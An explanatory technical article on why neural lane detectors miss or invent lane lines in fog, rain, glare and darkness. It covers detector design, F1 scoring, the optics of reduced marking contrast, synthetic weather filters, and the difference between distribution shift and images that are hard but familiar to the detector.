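# Camera-based lane detection in bad weather: why models fail in conditions they were trained on

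## How a neural network finds lane lines and how its errors are counted

Lane detection locates the lines that bound traffic lanes in images from a car's front camera. Driver-assistance systems use the result to warn a driver who drifts out of the lane, or to steer the car along its middle. Early programs searched for edges with hand-written filters and fitted lines through them. Most lane detectors are now neural networks, which learn from large sets of labelled road images to output the positions of the lane lines in a camera image.

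A lane detector makes a misdetection when it misses a real line or reports a false one, meaning a line that does not exist or is badly out of place. Misdetections become more frequent in rain, fog, glare and darkness, sometimes because the training images contained no such conditions. But they also happen in conditions that belong to the training distribution, the process that produced the training images. Explaining those errors requires knowing how a detector finds a line and what counts as an error.

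### From camera frame to steering wheel

*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) divides a typical lane-centring system into three modules. The detector finds the lines, a lateral controller calculates the steering angle that keeps the car midway between the two lines of its lane, and an actuator turns the wheel. The cycle repeats with each new frame.

*CLRNet* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a lane detector of the same name, short for Cross Layer Refinement Network, which researchers were still extending in 2026. The detector first shrinks the camera image to 800 by 320 pixels. A stack of learned filters, called the backbone, then turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly each part of the image matches each learned pattern. The version retrained in *CLRerNet* (Honda and Uchida, 2023) has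 three maps, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The coarse map captures the surroundings, which the detector needs to tell a lane line from other long white markings, and the fine map keeps the line's exact position.

The lines themselves start as guesses. CLRNet has a fixed number of candidate lines, spread evenly over the image at first and then adjusted during training. For each candidate it predicts:

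- a start point, an angle and a length;
- sideways offsets at 72 evenly spaced heights, which bend the straight line into shape;
- a confidence score between 0 and 1.

It does this three times, moving from the coarse map to the fine one, and each round corrects the line from the round before. Each round also compares the candidate line with the whole feature map, because a car or strong glare can completely hide a stretch of the line. The network then has to infer that stretch from the rest of the scene.

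Most candidates end up where there is no line, so a first rule drops every candidate whose score falls below a fixed threshold. A second rule, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring candidate where several overlap heavily. Duplicates arise because training teaches several candidates to trace the same line. N, Jadhav and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] CLRNet*, trained a variant with one candidate per line, which in principle doesn't need the second rule. Its F1 score (a benchmark score out of 100, explained below) was 40.7, compared with 79.7 for their ordinary version. The lines that remain after both rules go to the lateral controller.

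Both rules rely on the confidence score. During training, a program matches each labelled line with the candidates that fit it best, then sets the target score of those candidates to 1 and of all others to 0. The score therefore reflects whether a line is near the candidate, and only loosely how well the candidate traces it. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GFSR*, a detector built on CLRNet, measured a correlation of 0.40 between the usual score and how accurately the candidate is positioned. So the duplicate rule can discard the more accurately positioned of two candidates.

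Honda and Uchida tested how much CLRNet's accuracy depends on the way it scores its candidate lines. They left the candidates where they were and replaced each score with the candidate's true overlap with the best-fitting labelled line. F1 rose from 80.86 to 98.47, which is possible only if at least 97% of the labelled lines have an acceptable candidate. The network therefore proposed many of the lines it missed, but scored them too low. The test probably overstates the network's ability somewhat, since candidates are spread all over the image and a few will lie near a line by luck. Whether a score of 0.8 also means an 80% chance of being right is a separate question, known as calibration.

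### Other ways to output a line

CLRNet belongs to the anchor-line family of detectors, which start from straight reference lines, or anchors, and predict how the real line departs from each. These detectors do well on benchmarks. GFSR, for example, reached an F1 of 81.46 on CULane, the most common benchmark. But N and colleagues found that CLRNet has trouble bending a straight anchor into a sharp curve. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish four other families in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*.

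Pixel segmentation labels every pixel as lane line or background, and a further step has to assemble the lane pixels into lines. *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) introduced SCNN, a detector that gives each of up to four lines its own class and keeps those with an existence score above 0.5. For each line it keeps, SCNN picks the highest-scoring pixel in every twentieth row and joins these pixels with a smooth curve.

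Keypoint detectors find individual points on the lane lines, then group them into lines. Where a line is worn or hidden, missing or wrongly grouped points can make the whole detected line wrong.

Row-wise classification divides the image into horizontal rows and each row into cells. For each lane line, it picks the cell in each row where the line most probably runs. *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection* (2020) used 150 cells per row on CULane. The method is very fast, but it can record only one position per line in each row, and a nearly horizontal line can cross a row in several places.

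Curve fitting describes a lane line with a few coefficients. The survey *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024) gives the cubic x = ay³ + by² + cy + d, where x is the horizontal and y the vertical position in the image. The method takes little computation, and OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, uses it on a device much like a smartphone. However, an error in one coefficient moves the whole line.

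### Matches, misses and false lines

To score a detector, researchers compare its lines with lines that people drew on the same images. The usual rule comes from Pan and colleagues, who published it with CULane, a collection of 133,235 frames from traffic in Beijing. It draws every reported and every labelled line as a strip 30 pixels wide. The overlap of two strips A and B, or intersection over union (IoU), is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

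IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A reported line matches a labelled line if their overlap is at least 0.5, and each line can be matched only once. If two upright parallel strips, each 30 pixels wide, are shifted sideways from each other by d pixels, their overlap is (30 − d) / (30 + d). In an image 1,640 pixels wide, a shift of more than 10 pixels is enough to prevent a match.

Let TP (true positives) be the number of matches, FP (false positives) the reported lines without a match, and FN (false negatives) the labelled lines without one. Then:

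precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a road has 4 real lines and the detector reports 3, of which 2 match. Precision, the share of reported lines that match, is 2/3, or 0.67. Recall, the share of real lines that were found, is 2/4, or 0.5. F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. The third reported line may well be one of the missing lines, detected but placed 12 pixels to the side. In that case, the same error counts twice, once as a false line and once as a missed one.

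The effect is large in practice. N and colleagues counted the errors of a CLRNet variant on the CULane test images at several required overlaps:

| Required overlap | Matched | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77,054 | 10,853 | 27,832 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 60,510 | 27,397 | 44,376 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 19,522 | 68,385 | 85,364 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

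At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 27% of the labelled lines, with more than twice as many misses as false lines. All three rows use the same detector output and differ only in the rule for counting errors.

The labels are partly a matter of judgement too. Pan and colleagues asked annotators to mark lines that traffic hides or wear has erased by inferring them from the context, so some "missed" lines have no visible paint in the image. At a crossroads without lane lines, recall has no meaning, so CULane counts only the false lines. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) point out in *LanePerf* that when nobody has labelled an image, an empty output may be correct or may have missed every line.

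### What the two errors do to a car, and where to set the threshold

How much a missed line matters depends on which line it is. Sato and Chen give the example of a detector that misses the left line of the car's own lane but finds the far line of the lane to the left. The controller may then mistake the far line for the edge of the car's lane, compute a centre too far left, and steer towards it. If the detector finds only one line, the lane's width becomes uncertain. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, consider safe planning impossible in that case and give it a safety score of zero.

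A false line is harmful because it shifts the computed centre of the lane towards something that is not a lane boundary, such as a shadow, reflection or tyre mark that can look like one. Zhang and colleagues put such patterns into a driving simulator and saw wrong steering decisions that ended in crashes.

Lowering the threshold reduces missed lanes but adds false ones, and raising it does the opposite. In the example above, a lower threshold might let through two more candidates, one right and one false. Recall would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.60, and F1 would improve to 0.67. Honda and Uchida found F1 so sensitive to the threshold that they chose it by cross-validation, trying many values on held-out parts of the training data, and arrived at 0.39 for CULane. Users can still choose other values. Autoware's *Lane Detection Methods*, a guide from an open-source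 self-driving project, lists runs of CLRNet and its successor at thresholds from 0.4 down to 0.01.

The threshold with the best F1 may not be the best one for driving, because F1 counts false and missed lines equally, while their effects on driving may differ. A detector that scores candidate lines more accurately can reduce both types of error at once. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026) reports fewer errors of both types after changes to a detector's features and to how it ranks candidates, with F1 rising from 89.97 to 91.28 on the video benchmark VIL-100.

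### What an average leaves out

F1 gives the same weight to every line in view, whether it bounds the car's own lane or a lane two over. Sato and Chen ran four detectors, one from each of four families, through a simulated steering loop on 100 one-second clips. In ordinary conditions their F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.84, yet the car's average maximum distance from the lane centre was nearly the same for all four, between 0.18 and 0.21 metres. This narrow range is a firmer result than Sato and Chen's claim that a better F1 may even make driving worse. That claim is doubtful because it rests on a negative correlation between F1 and this distance, which is what a useful score should produce, since a smaller distance is better.

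Gamerdinger and colleagues ran LaneATT, an anchor-line detector, on ten-second simulated scenes and rated the safety of each frame from 0 to 1. Their F1 score counts points along the lines, with a tolerance of 10 centimetres. In one town scene, F1 was a respectable 0.80, but the mean safety score was 0.59. The detector found no lane at all in several frames, which can't be identified from either average, while its lines in the other frames were accurate and long enough.

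It also doesn't show how long a failure lasted. If a detector misses a line in ten of 100 consecutive frames, recall is 90% whether the misses are scattered or form a single gap. But with a single gap, at 20 frames per second and 100 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres without detecting the line. *Recursive Video Lane Detection* (2023) introduced two rates that separate these cases. The flickering rate is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the detector finds the line in one frame and misses it in the other, and the missing rate is the share in which it misses the line in both. Ten scattered misses produce 20 flickering pairs and no missing ones, while a single gap of ten produces 2 flickering pairs and 9 missing ones.

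Some detectors use earlier frames to reduce both flickering and missed lines. *SIGMA-Lane* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a flickering rate of 0.023 and a missing rate of 0.030 on VIL-100 for a detector that carries information forward from frame to frame. That missing rate could come from many two-frame lapses or from a few long ones. If a truck covers the line for a while, corrupted features can also enter the stored state and keep causing errors after the truck has gone, a risk the detector's design tries to limit.

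## What rain, fog, glare and darkness do to the image of a lane line

A lane detector can find a painted line because the paint looks brighter than the road beside it. Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, expressed this difference as Michelson contrast:

contrast = (Lm − Lb) / (Lm + Lb)

Here Lm is the brightness of the marking and Lb is the brightness of the road next to it. The contrast is 0 if the two are equally bright and 1 if the road is completely black. Bad weather and poor light can lower this contrast, obscure it with noise, or add bright shapes that can be mistaken for the line.

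### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of the line's light away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere towards it. Koschmieder's law, the standard formula for fog, combines the two effects:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of a point in clear air, I is its brightness in the foggy image, and A is the brightness of the fog. d is the distance in metres, t is the share of light that gets through, and β measures how dense the fog is.

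A marking and the road beside it are equally far away, so the fog adds the same amount of light, A(1 − t), to both. This amount cancels out when one brightness is subtracted from the other. What remains is the original difference multiplied by t, so contrast, measured against the fixed brightness of the fog, falls exponentially with distance:

C(d) = C0 exp(−βd)

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, defines visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. This distance is about 3/β, so a visibility of 100 metres means a β of about 0.03 per metre. In such fog, 86% of the contrast remains at 5 metres, 41% at 30 metres and 17% at 60 metres.

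Michelson contrast falls even faster, because fog also raises the total brightness in the denominator. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a marking with brightness 120 on a road with brightness 60 has a Michelson contrast of 0.33 in clear air. At 30 metres in the same fog, with a fog brightness of 200, the marking appears at about 167 and the road at about 143, which reduces the contrast to 0.08.

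The distant part of a lane line, which has the least contrast, also covers the fewest pixels. FogDrive's simulated cameras produce images 1,280 pixels wide with a 100-degree field of view, so a 15-centimetre line is about 2.7 pixels wide at 30 metres and 1.3 pixels at 60 metres.

At night, lamps light the fog. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes halos around street lamps and headlights, and a veil of light that the fog scatters back into the camera.

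### Rain

Streaks in the air are the most obvious sign of rain but probably do the least harm. A raindrop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens. According to *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), it gathers light from a field of about 165 degrees, compared with 70 to 100 degrees for common cameras. So it picks up light from the sky and tends to look brighter than the road behind it.

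The drop falls too fast for the camera to freeze, so it blurs into a streak. *EGVD* (2023) models a pixel's brightness as a mixture of light from the drop and light from the background. If both are steady, the formula becomes:

I = τ·Er + (T − τ)·Eb

T is the exposure time, τ is how long the drop covers the pixel, and Er and Eb are the light from the drop and the background. The bounds in *Single Image Deraining* (2019) imply that a drop covers a pixel for at most 3.9% of a 30-millisecond exposure. A drop five times as bright as the road would brighten the pixel by no more than 16%. *Rain rendering* also estimates that only 1.24% of drops in very heavy rain (50 millimetres an hour) and 0.7% in light rain are large enough to cover a whole pixel.

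Drops on the windscreen do more damage because they are too close to the camera to be in focus, and they bend light from elsewhere in the scene into the part of the image where the line should be. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, warn that a single drop on the lens can disable a camera of any resolution.

The wiper removes the drops but briefly blocks the camera's view. Autoware's *CES Community Demo #2* (2025) lists wipers in heavy rain among the difficult conditions for its lane detector. If a wiper completes one cycle per second, the blade crosses the view twice per second, and new drops collect between crossings. The same line can therefore be sharp in one frame and smeared in another a fraction of a second later.

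Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions, including towards the camera, but a film of water is smooth and reflects much of the light away like a mirror. At some angles, the camera records a reflection of the sky or a lamp over both the paint and the asphalt.

At night, markings depend on small glass beads in their surface, which reflect headlight beams back towards the car. Gibbons (2006), in *Pavement Marking Visibility Requirements During Wet Night Conditions*, explains why water weakens this effect. Light bends less entering glass from water than from air, so the beads direct it back less effectively, and the water film scatters more of it. *Human Factors Assessment of Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity* notes that reflection in the wet is only weakly correlated with reflection in the dry, so a marking that is bright on a dry night may be dim on a wet one.

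Certad and colleagues tested the combined effect on a closed track in Austria, using a rain simulator and a strong lamp. They measured the contrast in the video that a driver-assistance program was using to find the lane. The table gives the contrast before and inside the test zone for ordinary flat markings and for structured markings, whose raised surface lets water drain away.

| Test zone | Flat marking: before | Flat marking: inside | Structured marking: before | Structured marking: inside |
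|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dry | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Dusk, glare, dry | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Day, rain | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Dusk, glare and rain | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Night, glare, wet road | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

In all three wet tests, the second stripe of the dashed line, more than 18 metres ahead, was not visible. Two of the four researchers work for a company that makes road-marking materials, so the reported advantage of structured markings calls for some caution. The sharp drop in visibility in the wet is more convincing, because it affected both types of marking.

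At a contrast of 0.06, a marking is only about 13% brighter than the road. A bright rain streak can match that contrast, even though the streak would be much fainter than the same marking on a dry road.

### Glare

When a low sun or an oncoming headlight shines into the camera, the windscreen and lens scatter some of that light across the image. If this adds the same brightness V to the marking and the road, the contrast becomes:

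contrast = (Lm − Lb) / (Lm + Lb + 2V)

If a marking has brightness 120 and the road 60, a veil of light that adds 100 to both cuts the contrast from 0.33 to 0.16. A veil of 200 would push both above 255, the highest value a pixel can record, so both would be recorded as 255 and no later processing could recover the difference.

To avoid such saturation, the camera shortens its exposure, which darkens the rest of the image. The adjustment also takes time. If a camera needs 0.3 seconds to adapt at a tunnel exit, a car at 100 km/h travels 8 metres with a poorly exposed image. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues say that high-dynamic-range cameras, which record a wider span of brightness, largely solve this problem, but that reflections from glossy surfaces still make it hard to choose an exposure.

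Glare doesn't always hide the line. On the dry test track, the lamp barely changed the contrast of either marking. Certad and colleagues call their glare results inconclusive because they depended so much on where the lamp stood.

### Low light

The highest contrasts in the table come from a dry night. Headlights and glass beads make the paint stand out against an almost black road. Darkness becomes a problem beyond the reach of the headlights, or where other lamps and water interfere.

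Low light makes a marking harder to distinguish from the road because photons arrive in random numbers. A pixel that receives N photons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. Suppose a marking sends 2,000 photons to a pixel and the road sends 1,000. The signal is the difference, 1,000, and its noise is √3,000, or about 55, so the signal is about 18 times the noise. With 4.5% of the light, the counts fall to 90 and 45, and the signal is only about 4 times the noise, although the Michelson contrast is still 0.33. The camera's electronics add further noise, which doesn't shrink with the light.

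*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a test of person detection in drone images, describes a reduction to 4.5% as dim dusk rather than darkness.

A longer exposure collects more photons but adds motion blur. At 100 km/h, a car moves 83 centimetres during a 30-millisecond exposure. On a straight road this smears the line mostly along its own length, so a solid line loses little and a dashed line gets soft ends. The blur is worse when the car turns. At 10 degrees per second, the view shifts by 0.3 degrees during the exposure, or nearly 3 pixels in FogDrive's camera, which is enough to smear a line 30 metres away across about twice its width.

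### Erased lines and imitation lines

Fog, noise, saturation and blur remove evidence of real lane lines from an image, while other effects create evidence of lines that aren't there. Wet roads at night often cause both problems. For example, in *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025) photographed a German motorway with faint markings and bright reflections from traffic signs on the asphalt.

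Such reflections can look like lane markings. *Disparity Estimation of Planar Reflective Surfaces Using Specular Reflections* (2026) describes mirror-like highlights as close to white and much brighter than their surroundings, which also fits lane markings fairly well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues included white and yellow streetlight reflections among their simulated illusions because lane markings have the same colours. They also simulated the shadows of fences and wires, and the bright stripes cast by sunlight passing through railings. Shadows reduced the detectors' accuracy more than the other illusions did.

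Faint lines and reflections call for different remedies. Stretching the contrast of an image may bring out a faint line, but it also brings out reflections, and lowering the confidence threshold has the same drawback. Movement is a better clue. As the car moves, paint stays in place on the road, a lamp's reflection shifts, and the dashboard's reflection in the windscreen stays fixed in the image. A detector that processes one frame at a time can't use these differences.

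Both kinds of distortion can affect only part of the image. Fog may leave the nearest few metres of a line almost intact while hiding the far end, and a single drop may cover the left line but not the right. The image also changes quickly. On a road with street lamps every 40 metres, a car at 100 km/h passes one every 1.4 seconds, and each lamp's reflection sweeps across the wet surface as the car approaches.

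### What synthetic weather filters reproduce

Researchers rarely have real images of the same scene with and without fog, so they often add simulated weather to clear images. The position labels stay valid, and the researchers can choose how severe the weather is.

Fog filters have the firmest basis in physics. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) used Koschmieder's law to add fog to photographs of real streets, an approach that later projects adopted. It treated the fog as equally dense everywhere, which the paper calls a strong assumption. Real fog can be patchy, so a line may fade and reappear within a few car lengths.

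The formula also needs the distance to every pixel. FogDrive gets exact distances from its simulator, but distances in photographs have to be estimated. *SynFog* (2024) notes that errors in these estimates leave holes and sudden breaks in the fog. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) found that some earlier filters left distant areas completely clear and others tinted the fog blue or green.

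*Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) estimates distance from height in the image, from 0 metres at the bottom to 160 at the top. This gives 40 metres for a point halfway between the bottom and a horizon in the middle of the image, but the true distance is about 3 metres for a camera like FogDrive's, mounted 1.4 metres above a flat road. The filter therefore puts far too much fog over the nearest part of the lane line. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) does not use distance and blends the image with a cloudy pattern.

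Severity labels are also inconsistent. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) labels fog "heavy" at a visibility of 300 to 500 metres, though a line 30 metres away keeps at least 74% of its contrast in such fog. FogDrive's "light" fog is much denser, with a visibility of 165 metres.

Filters for the other conditions tend to reproduce the most visible effect and omit the rest:

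- **Rain:** Vinaykumar and Kamasani draw streaks over a slightly blurred and darkened image. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, blend a layer of rain into the picture and adjust brightness and contrast. Neither recipe includes the reflections or weakened markings of a wet road.
- **Drops on the lens:** Mammen and colleagues blur two to four ellipses in each image. A real drop would also bring in light from elsewhere in the scene.
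- **Glare:** the same group adds a bright spot at a random position. The spot saturates pixels realistically, but the rest of the image keeps its exposure.
- **Motion blur:** they smear the whole image sideways by 15 to 34 pixels, which is much harder on a lane line than ordinary forward motion.
- **Low light:** Vinaykumar and Kamasani reduce the photon count and add the right kinds of noise, but dim the whole scene evenly. Applied to a road, this would leave out headlights and reflective beads. Even for their drone images, training on artificially darkened pictures did not improve detection in real night images.

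Image generators can produce more complete scenes. *HG-Lane* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned clear CULane images into rain, fog, snow, dusk and night scenes. To keep the labels valid, it extracted the edges and lane markings from each original and made the generator follow them. This preserves edges and markings that real weather would erase from the image. After training on such images, CLRNet reached an F1 of 91.6 on the generated night scenes, the same as on the clear ones, which suggests that the lines remained easy to see.

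Filters that treat each image separately also don't reproduce the wiper's cycle, the camera's delayed exposure or the movement of reflections. Many add only one condition at a time, but the lowest contrasts on the Austrian test track came from water and glare together.

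## Familiar and unfamiliar conditions, easy and hard images

A lane detector may miss a line in fog because its training images showed no fog, or because the line is too faint even for a detector trained on thousands of foggy images. The driver sees the same failure either way, but adding foggy images to the training set is likely to help much more in the first case. Telling the two causes apart requires a precise definition of when training covers a condition.

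### What in-distribution means

A training set is a finite collection of images with labelled lane lines. To produce it, cars with cameras drove along certain roads at certain hours, and people chose which frames to keep and drew the lines. The training distribution is the probability distribution P(x, y) over images x and labels y that this process samples from. Running the same process again would produce different images from the same distribution.

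An input is in-distribution if the training distribution produces it with non-negligible probability. A camera is unlikely to record the same pixel values twice, so the probability has to refer to a kind of image, such as "daytime, with 2 to 10 millimetres of rain an hour". Somebody also has to decide how small a probability is negligible. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used "in-distribution" for the distribution itself. If the training images come from P, then P is the in-distribution, and some other distribution Q is the out-distribution.

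A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of training images and the distribution of images a model receives in use, so one odd image is not a shift. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023) contrasts the training distribution with the intended distribution, which covers the images a program is likely to receive. In its example, the training photographs show birds in trees, while the intended images also include birds on water and snow. A shift can exist even if the world hasn't changed, as when a lane detector trained only on summer drives is sold for use all year.

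### Three kinds of shift

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of tests for distribution shift, write the training distribution as a weighted mixture:

P_train = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_D P_D

Each P_d describes one domain, a group of similar images such as rainy ones, and q_d is that domain's share of the whole. The images the model receives in use form another mixture, with different shares.

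The most obvious shift occurs when a detector is used on images from a domain that was absent from its training data, such as snow for a detector trained in summer. A new camera or a new country can also cause this shift. Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt, But Don't Forget*, observed severe effects from moving a lane detector between datasets of the same general type.

A change in frequency needs no new kind of image. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the lines on dry roads and 75% in rain (the figures are invented), and every frame contains the same number of lines. If 10% of the frames are rainy, average recall is

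0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93

In a wetter season, with rain in 40% of the frames, it becomes

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87

The detector now misses 130 of every 1,000 lines instead of 70, although its miss rate in each condition has not changed. Rain accounts for 25 of the original 70 misses and 100 of the new 130.

The average can't identify this cause, since recall would also fall to 0.87 if the camera deteriorated. Measuring recall separately for each condition would distinguish the two causes, provided that the conditions are narrow enough. The 0.75 for rain might be an average of 0.80 in drizzle (80% of rainy frames) and 0.55 in downpours (20%). If downpours rose to half of the rainy frames, recall in rain would drop to about 0.68. Someone who recorded only "dry" and "rain" would think that the detector had got worse.

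A change in how often each condition appears can also raise average accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained a network on driving images, about half of them taken by day, to recognise which of nine types of object were present, such as cars and traffic lights. Its accuracy was 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on a set with no daytime images. Earlier studies had found that networks did worse at night when they had to draw boxes around objects or trace their outlines. Koh and colleagues suggest that a pair of tail lights is enough to show that a car is present, but not exactly where it ends. Lane detection also depends on exact positions, so the box and outline results are probably a better guide to it.

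The remaining kind of shift changes the relation between image and label. *ElasticLaneNet* (Feng, Lan and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from two lane datasets. At a crossroads where cars may turn left or go straight on, SDLane labels two lanes with four lines, while CULane labels no lanes. A detector that learned SDLane's rule would report four lines there, and CULane's scoring would count all four as false, even if the detector had trained on more images labelled under SDLane's rule.

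Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the standard terms "covariate shift" and "concept shift". In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes while the distribution of labels for a given image, p(y|x), stays the same. This includes both new kinds of image and changes in how often familiar kinds appear. In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not.

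The distinction doesn't hold for images unlike any in the training set. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in p(y|x) is ill-defined when the training and test inputs don't overlap. If no training image shows a snow-covered road, the training labels don't determine whether a buried line counts as a lane line, so there was no rule for such images that could have changed.

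### Familiar images can be hard, and unfamiliar ones easy

Familiarity depends on the training distribution. Difficulty depends on how likely the detector is to err. The two often go together, but all four combinations are possible:

| | Easy for the detector | Hard for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition was in training** | Dry day, clear markings | Heavy rain |
| **Condition was not in training** | Clear road paint of an unseen colour | Snow covering the lines |

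The unseen paint is easy because the features the detector learned, such as a long bright strip on a darker surface, still fit. Heavy rain can be hard even when the training set includes it, for the same physical reasons that make the picture hard for a human to read. These examples are illustrative, and we would need measured scores for each condition to know which cell a real detector's rainy images belong in.

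The clearest example of an unfamiliar but easy condition in the tests by Koh and colleagues comes from text. They trained a language model to predict star ratings from reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics. It predicted the right rating for 75.4% of new reviews in those categories and 83.1% of reviews of beauty products, a category it had not been trained on, apparently because beauty reviews are easier to rate.

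That result also shows why a low score in an unseen condition is weak evidence that unfamiliarity caused it. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the unseen category and compared the two. On clothing reviews, the model trained without them was 75.2% accurate, and the model trained with them was 83.0% accurate. Unfamiliarity explains about 8 of the first model's roughly 25 percentage points of error, while the other 17 remained even for the model trained on clothing reviews.

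### Borderline cases

Showing the same foggy frame to two lane detectors, one trained with fog and one without, can help distinguish an unfamiliar condition from a hard image. The frame is in-distribution for the first detector and out-of-distribution for the second, so the frame alone can't show whether it is familiar. If only the detector trained without fog misses the line, the lack of fog training is the likely cause. If both miss it, the fog may have obscured too much of the line, and training the second detector on foggy images might not have helped.

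Combinations of conditions are harder to classify, for example if training included night, rain and roadworks but never all three at once. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder et al., 2024) describes a common distinction between an edge case, in which one quantity such as visibility reaches an extreme, and a corner case, in which ordinary conditions combine into a rare situation. Its example of a corner case is moderate rain on a curved road in dense traffic with sudden braking.

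A combination of conditions may require something that none of them requires alone. BASt's *Road markings*, a page from Germany's federal road institute, lists white as the colour for permanent lines and yellow for temporary ones. Road crews often leave the white lines in place during roadworks, so a detector must tell yellow from white to find the valid lane. This is fairly simple by day, and an ordinary wet road at night may have no yellow lines. But at roadworks on a wet night, the detector has to tell the colours apart among reflections, under lamps that may tint both.

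*Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025), a dataset of simulated aerial images, treats combinations of weather conditions as a distribution shift. Each of its weather training sets concentrates on one condition, while the test images may have several at high intensity.

Whether the combination of night, rain and roadworks is out-of-distribution depends on why it was missing from the training data. If the camera crew filmed roadworks only by day, the training data could never have included it, so it is out-of-distribution. If the cameras ran on every drive and the three conditions happened not to coincide, the combination may be in-distribution but absent from the sample.

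Training sets often lack rare conditions. If a condition occurs on one drive in 1,000 and the training set comes from 1,000 independent drives, the chance that it never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Taking 100 frames from each drive gives 100,000 images but leaves this chance unchanged if the condition lasts for the whole drive. Koopman uses a lottery to make the same point in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Jackpots are part of Powerball, but someone who studies a million tickets will almost certainly see none, because the odds are 1 in 292 million.

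*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) avoids this awkward case by defining in-distribution data through the training set itself, so missing kinds of image form "holes" in the distribution. This definition is closer to what the detector was trained on, but it makes the boundary depend on chance, because two training sets gathered in the same way would have different holes. Defining the distribution by the process that gathers the data is more stable, but an in-distribution image may then be of a kind the detector never saw in training. Explaining a particular miss therefore also requires knowing how many similar examples the training set contained.

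### Why a miss in rain need not be a shift

The argument has two premises and a modest conclusion:

1. The training distribution produced rainy images with non-negligible probability.
2. Covering a condition in training does not guarantee a low error rate in it.
3. So a detector can miss a line in rain without any distribution shift.

Anyone with access to a detector's training images can check the first premise by counting. The premise has to hold for the kind of rain in which the miss occurred, not just for rain in general. A thousand frames of daytime drizzle don't cover a night-time downpour with drops on the windscreen, so a miss in that downpour may well be due to unfamiliarity.

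*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) provides strong evidence for the second premise. After training, the paper's image classifier still got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, though no images could be more familiar to it. That number is small, but *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) noted that even the best image classifiers of the time failed on more than 1 in 100 new images from the distribution they were designed for, despite being allowed five guesses per image.

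We should also expect higher error in a familiar condition that is less common in the training data, because training usually minimises the average error over all images. If 10% of the images show rain and the rest are dry, lowering the error in rain by 9 percentage points improves the average only as much as lowering the error on dry roads by 1 point. A network with limited capacity may therefore fit rainy images less well than dry ones.

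Koopman's account of edge cases seems to contradict the second premise. Koopman pictures the training data as two clusters of points, one for dry days and one for wet days. A road still damp after rain lies between the clusters, and a frozen or flooded road lies far outside both. According to Koopman, the usual presumption is that the system will properly handle any new point inside a cluster. Koopman then defines edge cases as things that training data under-represent or omit, and adds that every mistake an automated vehicle makes, except those caused by equipment defects, is by definition an edge case on which it was under-trained.

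Treating every error as proof of under-training has some merit as a way to assign responsibility, because a company can't then excuse a crash by calling the situation rare. But it is circular as an explanation, because "under-trained" then means only that the system made an error, and the hard but familiar cell of the table is empty by definition. Calling a system under-trained also implies that more training would fix the problem, which may not be true. Koopman acknowledges that retraining on a known problem doesn't always work, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. No amount of training can remove irreducible error, which remains when the image doesn't contain enough information to locate the line.

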